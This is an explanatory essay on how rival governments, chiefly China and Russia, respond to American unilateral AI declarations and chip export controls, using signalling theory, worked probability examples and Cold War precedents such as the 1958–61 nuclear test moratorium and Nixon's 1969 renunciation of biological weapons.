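# How rival states respond to unilateral AI safety declarations and compute-governance commitments

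## What counts as a unilateral commitment, and what counts as a response to it?

A unilateral declaration is a public statement of policy or restraint that a state makes without a treaty and without waiting for others. Governments made such statements about nuclear tests and biological weapons during the Cold War, and they now make them about artificial intelligence. Some promise that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, some publish principles for military AI and ask other states to sign them, and some forbid their companies to sell certain chips abroad. The governments with the most at stake are rivals, which compete with the declaring state in AI or military power and are not its allies. The main rivalry in AI is between the United States and China, with Russia as a third party that matters more in weapons and diplomacy than in chips.

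International law leaves a rival largely free to do as it likes. Under the UN International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), one state's declaration does not by itself create an obligation for any other state. Whether a declaration changes a rival's conduct is therefore a question of fact. It is hard to settle because governments act for many reasons, and the press readily describes whatever a rival does next as its response.

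### Compute, and why governments try to control it

Much of the argument between Washington and Beijing concerns compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments turn to compute first. AI systems also need skilled people, data and algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a working model), but data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to withhold, whereas compute is physical. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with a heavy power supply. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, officials can count them and measure their performance, and a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Ownership is also concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski,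 2026) estimates that two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most capable systems.

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or limiting access to compute. A government can use it to see who is building what, to direct chips towards some users and away from others, or to enforce a ban. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms improve, so the same capability needs fewer chips each year, and that some dangerous specialised systems need few chips to begin with. Controls also give the excluded side a reason to smuggle chips or build its own chip industry.

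States can govern compute in other ways than by stopping chip sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier works on how states could police an AI agreement. Seven include a registry of where chips are, five include reports on how owners use their compute, and only three include export controls on AI chips. In practice, export controls have dominated American policy towards China, probably because a state can impose them without its rival's help.

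### Export controls and licences

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology to a destination without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the main system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the bureau's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, the regulations cover goods, software and technology, and apply to the first sale, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip can therefore remain subject to US law long after it leaves the country.

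The International Trade Administration, a US agency that advises exporters, puts the share of products that need no export licence at 95 percent, though exporters must find out whether their own products need one. For AI chips, that depends on a performance threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces this approach to American rules of October 2022 and October 2023 and points to a weakness in them. The rules depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when a middleman in a third country passes it on, and stop a barred company from renting the same computing power over the internet, but they provide no way to do any of these things.

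Later rules make some of the missing checks licence conditions. A US rule of January 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) requires the buyer to screen its customers, an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the country, and the applicant to list remote users in eight places, including China and Russia. An older licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as the destination, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences in such cases. These rules still leave the problem of knowing what happens to a chip abroad. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divide this problem into where a chip is, who is using it and for what, and look for checks that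 could be working within about a year. Location verification is a technical means of confirming where an exported chip is.

### A promise, an open declaration and a binding rule

People use the term AI "commitment" for promises of restraint, declarations that others may join, and rules with legal force. These differ in who bears the burden, which matters a great deal to a rival.

In a promise of restraint, a government announces that it will not do something it could do, though no law binds it to the promise. If it keeps the promise and would otherwise have acted, it gives up a capability or part of a lead. It gives up nothing if it never meant to act, or if it worded the promise so loosely that nothing could count as a breach. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, and contrast it with a costly signal, which requires a sacrifice that an insincere government would be unlikely to accept.

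A state's unilateral declaration can occasionally bind it in law, but the conditions are strict. CCDCOE's *Legally binding unilateral declarations of States*, a reference text from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists two: the speaker must be authorised, as heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are presumed to be, and the content must be clear and specific. If there is doubt, the declaration is read narrowly. The text expresses doubt that governments' position papers on cyberspace meet these conditions. Most official statements on AI use similarly general language and probably don't meet them either.

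An open declaration is a text that one government drafts and then invites others to sign. Signing requires almost nothing of them. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, rests on a non-binding declaration of this kind, and in June 2026 thirty-five governments signed a companion "AI Opportunity Statement". By August, however, Washington was considering adding a condition. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* carries a Reuters account of a draft State Department letter warning the thirty-five that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out, or whether officials would change it first. If it went out in that form, the burden would fall on third countries such as Kazakhstan, which had joined both the American initiative and a Chinese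 one.

The burden of a binding rule usually falls on the rival. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* sets out the terms. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying shipments to American-owned companies. They also need one if they know a data centre abroad will use the chips to serve companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain approval. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented foreign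 data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. How much of that supply China loses depends on enforcement.

Such measures can also hurt companies and users outside the rival state. The rule could complicate sales for Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in question. International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown* reports that shares in two Malaysian companies with a stake in the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20 per cent the next day. Sometimes the rival is hardly affected at all. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before it let any foreign person use its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.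 Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

### Each government plays both parts

Washington and Beijing each make unilateral commitments and respond to the other's. In October 2025 China issued its own export controls on rare earths, battery materials and synthetic diamonds, and for the first time claimed authority over certain goods made outside China. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) found them highly similar to American rules. In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, and the State Department's draft letter shows Washington working out how to respond.

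Russia was among the 29 countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Moscow's best-known unilateral declaration came in 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. A text that rivals issue together is neither a unilateral commitment nor a response to one, because no state has gone first. An example is the "Declaration Toward Peace" that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin released in Shenzhen in November 2026, which analysts in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) found vague.

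### Six ways to respond

| Response | What the rival does | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Lets the declaration pass, though it had occasion to speak | No mention in speeches, press briefings or official summaries of meetings |
| Criticism | Objects, or threatens to act, and stops there | A statement by a ministry or spokesperson that condemns the declaration |
| Counter-statement | Issues a declaration or plan to compete with the first one, not to join it | A published text with different principles, for the same audience |
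| Rival institution | Founds a standing body that does similar work on its own terms | A founding agreement, a headquarters, a list of members |
| Matching commitment | Pledges to observe the same restraint | A pledge about the rival's own conduct, with the same scope |
| Countermeasure | Imposes a material cost on the first state or its firms | A legal notice with a date, followed by blocked shipments, fines or lost sales |

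These responses are ordered roughly by how much the rival has to do, and those that require more are not necessarily more hostile. For example, a matching commitment is much friendlier than criticism but requires far more of the government that makes it. A rival can also respond in several of these ways at once.

Different parts of one government may even respond at different steps in the same week. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that on 17 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry declared its "firm opposition" to the new American chip rule and said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi met Trump two days later, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's official summary of the meeting did not mention chips. That week is best recorded as criticism, because a ministry speaks for the state. The omission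 is still worth recording as a possible sign that Beijing did not want the quarrel to spread.

The ministry's threat also counts as criticism until someone carries it out. Chinese ministries use this language so often that it is a poor guide to what they will do. Business Recorder's *China slams US 'bullying' over new warnings on Huawei chips* quotes the Commerce Ministry vowing "firm steps" in May 2025, after an American warning about chips from the Chinese company Huawei. China took a real countermeasure in December 2024, when it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. Beijing suspended that ban in November 2025. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 on 24 November 2026, a week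 after its threat over the chip rule.

A rival can match a promise of restraint by making the same promise, because the promise limits whoever makes it. This doesn't work for chip export controls, which limit the rival. When China writes export controls on the American model and applies them to American buyers, they are a countermeasure, if they are a response at all. A matching commitment on compute would have to limit what the rival does with its own chips.

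### Four tests

The clearest evidence of a response is that the rival names what it is responding to, as the Commerce Ministry did on 17 November. Governments can have good reasons not to do this. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the 2024 minerals ban as "widely seen as retaliation" for American chip controls. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites trade researcher Zhou Mi, who presents the controls as primarily serving China's own security and development. When a government doesn't name what it is responding to, the case for calling its action a response is weaker, but the action may still be one.

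The timing also has to fit. A spokesperson can answer within a day, while a regulation takes weeks or months to draft. But a large government is always doing something within a month of any given event, and another schedule may explain the date better. China first suspended its minerals ban for a year, then renewed the suspension for only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the new date roughly matches the expiry of the two countries' tariff deal. That is a simpler explanation for the short renewal than a mild reprisal over the chip rule.

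An act is not a response if the rival had already planned it. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* calls the Shanghai organisation a counterweight to Pax Silica. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed WAICO about five months earlier, going by the chronology in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), so WAICO cannot have begun as a response to Pax Silica. It may still work as a counterweight, and Beijing may have sped it up or recruited harder because of the American initiative, but the claim that Beijing did so needs separate evidence.

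The last test is whether the response imposes a burden on anyone. Unlike the other tests, it measures how substantial a response is rather than whether something counts as one, since criticism burdens no one and can still be an obvious reply. A countermeasure burdens the declaring state or its firms, a matching commitment burdens the rival, and a response that burdens no one consists only of words.

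Suppose a state called Arden announces in March that no company in the country will use more than a fixed amount of compute to train a model before the end of the year. In May its rival, Brack, decrees that companies in Brack must obtain a licence before any large training run, and that none may exceed Arden's limit before the end of the year. Newspapers in Arden report that Brack has followed their country's lead.

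The decree mentions "recent developments abroad" but doesn't name Arden, so the evidence from naming is thin. Ten weeks is a plausible time to draft a decree. But Brack's technology ministry had published a draft of the licensing scheme the previous November, four months before Arden spoke, so that half of the decree is not a response to Arden. The draft contained no limit on training. The limit is new, and it copies Arden's figure and end date, which largely makes up for the missing name, so it counts as a matching commitment. How much it matters depends on what companies in Brack were about to do. If the largest run that any of them could manage this year would reach a tenth of the limit, the limit restrains no one, and Brack gets good headlines without giving anything up. If one of them had installed the chips for a run above the limit and now leaves them idle, Arden's restraint has led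 to some restraint in Brack.

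## When should a rival believe a promise of restraint?

Before copying Arden's limit, Brack's government had to judge whether Arden would keep to it. Matching the limit would spare both countries a race if Arden was sincere, but if Arden was bluffing, Brack would leave its chips idle while Arden secretly trained a larger model. Real governments face the same choice, usually without being able to see inside the other state's laboratories.

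Rival states start out suspicious of each other, even when neither wants a fight. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this is because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Similarly, the owner of a data centre full of AI chips can use it to look for security holes in its own networks or in somebody else's.

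Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited is the main cause of the security dilemma. A state has to assume the worst about its rival if a single deception would ruin it, but otherwise it can wait and see what the rival does. In AI, a government's response to a rival's promise therefore depends heavily on whether it thinks it could catch up after losing a year.

### Why an announcement alone tells a rival so little

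A state usually can't convince a rival just by saying what it intends. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows why with a simple bargaining model. One state decides how much to take from another, which then gives way or fights. Before that, the second state may announce which interests it would go to war for. Suppose that the announcement carries no penalty, and that the first state takes less from states that sound determined. Then every state will sound determined, including those that would give way, so the first state learns nothing from the announcement and takes as much as it would have taken anyway.

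Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. German leaders knew that Russia would say this whether or not it was prepared to fight.

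Fearon was writing about insincere threats, which hide weakness, but the same difficulty arises with insincere promises of restraint, which hide ambition. A government that plans to race ahead wants its rivals to slow down, so it has good reason to promise restraint in the same words as a government that means it.

Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. Fearon allowed that it can affect some kinds of bargaining, and that a state may protect its reputation for honesty if it expects to face the same situation often. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that cheap talk can convey more precise information when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. Washington and Beijing could presumably learn something from each other's statements about an AI accident that threatened both, but they should expect to learn much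 less from statements about what AI systems each is training.

### How much should a statement change the rival's mind?

Suppose Brack thinks there is a 0.4 probability that Arden is sincere, and will reciprocate only if that probability rises above 0.6. When Arden makes its statement, Brack can update its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. To do this, Brack has to estimate how likely a sincere state would be to make the statement and how likely an insincere one would be.

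Say that 90 per cent of sincere states would make the statement and 80 per cent of insincere ones would too. Out of 100 states like Arden, 40 are sincere and 36 of those speak, while 60 are insincere and 48 of those speak. Of the 84 states that make the statement, 36 are sincere:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43

Brack's belief has hardly moved, and Brack does not reciprocate. Suppose instead that the statement commits Arden to something painful, so that only 20 per cent of insincere states would make it. Then only 12 insincere states make the statement, and Brack's belief that Arden is sincere rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, well above the threshold.

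Only the insincere states behave differently between the two cases. With these figures, the statement persuades Brack if fewer than 40 per cent of insincere states would make it, regardless of how well it is worded. Silence also becomes informative in the second case, lowering the rival's belief that a state is sincere from 0.4 to about 0.08, because most states that stay silent are insincere.

The threshold depends on what Brack could gain or lose by reciprocating. Suppose it would gain two units if Arden is sincere and lose three if Arden is not. Brack then breaks even when the probability that Arden is sincere is 0.6. If Brack would lose eight units by being deceived, the threshold rises to 0.8, and even the painful statement is not enough to meet it. This illustrates Jervis's point about exploitation, and it suggests that the same declaration might reassure a rival about a minor military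 system but not about the most capable AI models.

Officials can't count how many insincere states would make a given statement, so they have to estimate it from what a state gives up or risks by making it. That burden has to be heavier for insincere states than for sincere ones. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied this condition to risk, arguing that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Laboratory experiments described in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects in Kydd's model, but they don't show that real rivals often come to trust each other.

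A rival that correctly understands Arden's intentions may still be unable to trust its promise. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to the same path. Fearon described two gunslingers who understand each other perfectly but, without a sheriff, still cannot trust each other. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A promise between such rivals has to change what the promiser will want to do later, which is harder than revealing what it wants now.

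### Four ways to make a promise costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie hands, by creating a penalty for going back on a commitment, or sink costs, by incurring a cost up front. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) noted that these differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

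| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the bill? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public AI policy statement, or a vote in an international body |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
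| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can win back some of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

CSET's examples vary a good deal in how well they would separate honest states from dishonest ones. A policy statement constrains a government only if voters, the legislature or allies would punish a breach. Otherwise, a dishonest state could make the same statement just as easily. Testing facilities are expensive, but a state that wants powerful AI for bad reasons also has reason to build them, since it needs to know whether its systems work. Interpretable models have the same weakness because they are useful to whoever owns them, so an insincere state would also recover its investment.

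Chip accounting looks more promising for compute. It imposes a burden every month, and the rival learns something each time if it can see the accounts. Quek noted that a state may stop bearing instalment costs of this kind. If Arden can shut down the accounting system whenever it likes, it needs a second commitment, such as a public pledge, to make the first believable.

Quek also tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that "Country X" had threatened to go to war with "Country Z" over territory. The signal carried one of the four types of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and participants judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. For three of the mechanisms, only a high cost made the threat more credible. Reducible costs did so even when they were low. This suggests that a token sacrifice may not make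 a promise about AI more credible, but the evidence is only suggestive because the participants were members of the public judging a threat between unnamed countries, not officials judging a promise about AI.

CSET observed that private companies lead much AI innovation and may have different motives from their governments, so a rival can receive a reassuring signal from a ministry and an alarming one from a company laboratory at the same time. It also pointed to a tension between transparency and security, since the information a state reveals to make its promise believable may also weaken its security.

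### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought that rivals could escape mistrust by starting with small steps. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk he gave to Tocsin, a student disarmament group. He argued that every move in the Cold War brought a matching military reaction from the other side, and he found this encouraging because conciliatory moves might be matched too.

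Charles Osgood called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side begins by announcing a small conciliatory move, then makes it without waiting for a deal, according to Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*. If the other side reciprocates, the moves grow. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* adds that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. President Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Whether Cold War leaders succeeded because of such steps is disputed, and RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* examines the question for the Soviet cuts of the late 1980s.

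The usual objection is that the rival will accept the concession and give nothing back. The rival might also see the concession as a sign of weakness and take advantage of it. Jervis noted that this risk is greater for a large power, whose retreat can look weak when the same retreat by a small power would look normal. Osgood insisted on small steps, which limit how much the state that moves first can lose.

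Small steps are also weak signals, because an insincere state loses little by taking them. Suppose 90 per cent of sincere states and 70 per cent of insincere ones would take a given step. Brack's belief that Arden is sincere would rise from 0.40 to 0.46 after the first step, then to 0.52, 0.59 and 0.65, so Arden would need four steps to pass the threshold of 0.6. Even this assumes that each step provides independent evidence. A deceiver who has decided to comply for a year will take the fourth step as readily as the first, and if Brack suspects this, its belief should stay near 0.46 however many steps Arden takes.

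Reversibility causes a similar difficulty. A state that can easily undo a step is safer if its rival accepts the concession without reciprocating, but the rival knows that the next government can undo it too. GRIT therefore seems best suited to rivals who have misjudged each other and need a low-risk way to find out. It gives much less protection against a state waiting for one very large gain.

### Could a state with a decisive lead reassure its rivals?

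In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' existence, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for one country's ability to get its way over all others indefinitely. They doubt that AI is certain to provide such an advantage, or even that it could. But if the United States seemed likely to gain one, a rival that feared for its survival might attack first to prevent it. They do not consider the separate policy of promising not to build such AI at all.

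A promise of restraint on AI is harder to believe than an ordinary promise for two reasons. First, costs that look large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made enormously richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, since new people take office and overwhelming power may tempt people who were content without it.

Their formal model shows how this affects sunk costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would leave each side 50 worse off, and that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained state would spend up to 50 on a signal that averted the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 150, because it would avoid the war and dominate afterwards. An aggressive state will therefore spend any amount that a restrained one would, which is the reverse of Kydd's condition, so burning money does not show that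 a state is restrained. Instalment costs fail as signals for much the same reason.

Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. With a penalty of 30, the aggressive state still gains 70 by breaking it. With a penalty of 100 or more, it gains nothing. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it without ever learning which kind it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments might want to, but a state with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from them.

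They therefore consider many options, including some that Washington could begin soon and others that depend on technology that does not exist.

| Option | Main obstacles | What an adversary could check |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy: regular assurances through official and unofficial channels | Private assurances are cheap talk | Whether officials stay consistent, though not what they would do with overwhelming power |
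| Model specifications: writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave | Training does not reliably make systems comply, and developers can cheaply undo it | The published text, but not the behaviour of secret or altered systems |
| Hardware limits: chips that prevent certain dangerous capabilities | The technology may take several years, and general research ability could still produce new weapons | Little at present |
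| Appointments: leaders with a record of restraint | People change and leave office | Public careers, though not private views |
| Rules for government use of AI: audits and limits on access to unrestricted models | They add only minor friction | The rules, but not whether agencies follow them |
| Secret weapons programmes: fuller reporting to Congress and a pledge of defensive use | The change might suggest that new weapons are coming | The change in policy, but not the programmes |
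| War powers: a duty to consult Congress before using force | Earlier bills failed, and a short or unmanned strike might escape the wording | The law, and compliance in any open conflict |
| Escrow: chips or other assets that a third party holds and can confiscate | The amount may be too small, or the United States may take it back by force | Whether the assets are there |
| Active shields: weapons that cannot strike first | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would remain | The design, given intrusive inspection, plus a search for unshielded replacements |
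| Automatic degradation: key assets that lock or destroy themselves after a first strike | False alarms, and new systems built outside the scheme | The trigger, given similar inspection |

The measures that an adversary can check most easily tend to be the least binding. China or Russia could read a new American law on the day it passed, but its wording might leave a large gap. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 war powers bill that covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

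Options that would remove the ability to attack are much harder to verify. An adversary would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States, an intrusion any American government would find difficult to accept. A safe system might also help to build an unsafe successor.

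Escrow is the most interesting option for compute governance because it avoids part of this trade-off. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely. The host could count the chips, and seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. To avoid this penalty, the United States would have to strike its adversary and the host at the same time. The arrangement would still depend on how many chips remained at home, which the host could not see. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such terms today, and they are not sure that it should.

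Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation governments are actually in, where a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other countries. Suppose the rival gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. It then sees a one in eight chance that all three are true. Measures that halved the chance of the United States using its advantage this way would reduce that to one in sixteen, which might be enough to prevent a war even if the rival remained far from convinced. Washington would have trouble knowing whether it had done enough, because a rival that wants further concessions has a reason to sound unconvinced. Patell and Guest concede that Washington might find out only when it was too late.

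## What happened when states gave up weapons or tests unilaterally?

Governments were giving up weapons or tests unilaterally long before AI, and archives, defectors and later admissions have since revealed much of what their rivals were doing. In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, and the United States eventually stopped too. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly went on developing them. In 1991 the two countries announced deep nuclear cuts eight days apart. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and Russia and China refused to make the same promise.

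### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests and asked the United States and Britain, then the only other nuclear powers, to do the same. Khrushchev (1958) told China's premier in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai on the Prohibition of Nuclear Testing* that the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound by its promise if the other two kept testing.

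Moscow gave up little at first by halting its tests. It had just finished a heavy series, and the United States was about to begin one. If Washington joined the halt, it would give up the kind of data Moscow had just collected. If it refused, Moscow could blame it and resume testing. An insincere government would gladly have made the same offer, so the offer was weak evidence that Moscow was sincere.

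Eisenhower (1958) made much the same complaint on 8 April in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*. He wrote that the Soviet Union had promised "in bold headlines" to stop testing and added "in small type" that it might not. He repeated older American proposals, including an end to making nuclear material for weapons, and suggested that experts from both sides study how to police a ban. He was also thinking about the audience. The day before, he had remarked that one possible counter-proposal might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

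The offer of technical talks mattered more than the complaint. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Soviet halt put Washington under great political pressure. Eisenhower was interested in stopping, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing. He decided only after scientists from both sides had spent the summer in Geneva working out which tests they could detect. On 22 August, the day after they finished their report and 144 days after the Soviet halt, he offered to suspend American tests for a year once treaty talks began on 31 October. His *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) made any extension conditional on a working inspection system and progress towards wider arms control.

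Both sides then hurried to test before the deadline. Eisenhower was already inclined in July to let the Atomic Energy Commission add whatever tests it really needed, according to Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958). The Defense Nuclear Agency counts 37 American explosions in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, 18 of them safety experiments. They brought the year's total to 77, more than in the three previous record years combined. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes this partly to the approaching moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in late September, as its own declaration allowed, and fired two more small devices on 1 and 3 November, just after the talks opened.

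Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (7 November 1958) announced that the late Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would refrain from testing for the time being. This may well have saved the moratorium, because an American test would have given Moscow a reason to test again.

The two countries then went almost three years without testing, under separate and fairly loose promises. In August 1959 Moscow pledged not to test unless the West did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. That December, Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse but promised to give notice before any new test (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). He added that weapons research and laboratory experiments had continued during the moratorium and would go on.

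On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would test again, though neither the United States nor Britain had done so. France, which was not part of the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960, so Moscow could claim that the West had already broken the condition in its 1959 pledge. Washington had learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence, as another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records, and replied about two hours after it was made. The next day the White House (1961) called the decision "atomic blackmail". On 5 September Kennedy (1961) ordered American tests in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*. By the time of the first American test, Washington had announced ten Soviet explosions. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962.

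American analysts set out Moscow's likely motives for resuming tests within days, in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). The Soviet military increasingly wanted new data, above all for missile defence, and Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had expected Washington to resume first and take the blame. They also thought the leaders made their decision in late July, after months of preparation at the test sites.

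Governments could check parts of the moratorium from a distance. The Geneva experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But small underground tests look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev strongly opposed this, and Burr and Montford quote his later explanation that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by banning tests everywhere except underground. The moratorium's other weakness was that a government could prepare to resume testing while still observing it, and detectors could not reveal those preparations.

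### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). A top-secret order dated the same day put the policy into effect (National Security Council, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*). It renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and turned research towards defence, but kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*). The secret order therefore matched the public promise, but the Soviet Union had no way of knowing that.

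The United States gave up a real arsenal when it renounced offensive biological weapons in 1969. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists two types of lethal agent for use against people, three types of incapacitating agent and two types of weapon against crops. But Nixon didn't need them much. He regarded their effects as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and he kept his nuclear weapons. His announcement, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), said that the existing programmes lacked direction after more than 15 years without a review. According to the Office of the Historian, the decision was also meant to prepare the way for the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol and for a new convention against biological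 weapons.

The Soviet Union had already put a proposal before the UN that autumn to outlaw chemical and biological weapons together. The American and Soviet foreign ministers discussed it in a conversation listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In March 1971, 16 months after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and so appeared at the time to have matched the American commitment.

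The Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian biotechnology organisation that did much of the secret work, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It is doubtful that this was a response to Nixon. Tucker and Mahan describe both countries as having advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, so Moscow was at least partly continuing something it already wanted to do. It had promised Nixon nothing in 1969, but it did break its later commitment under the Biological Weapons Convention.

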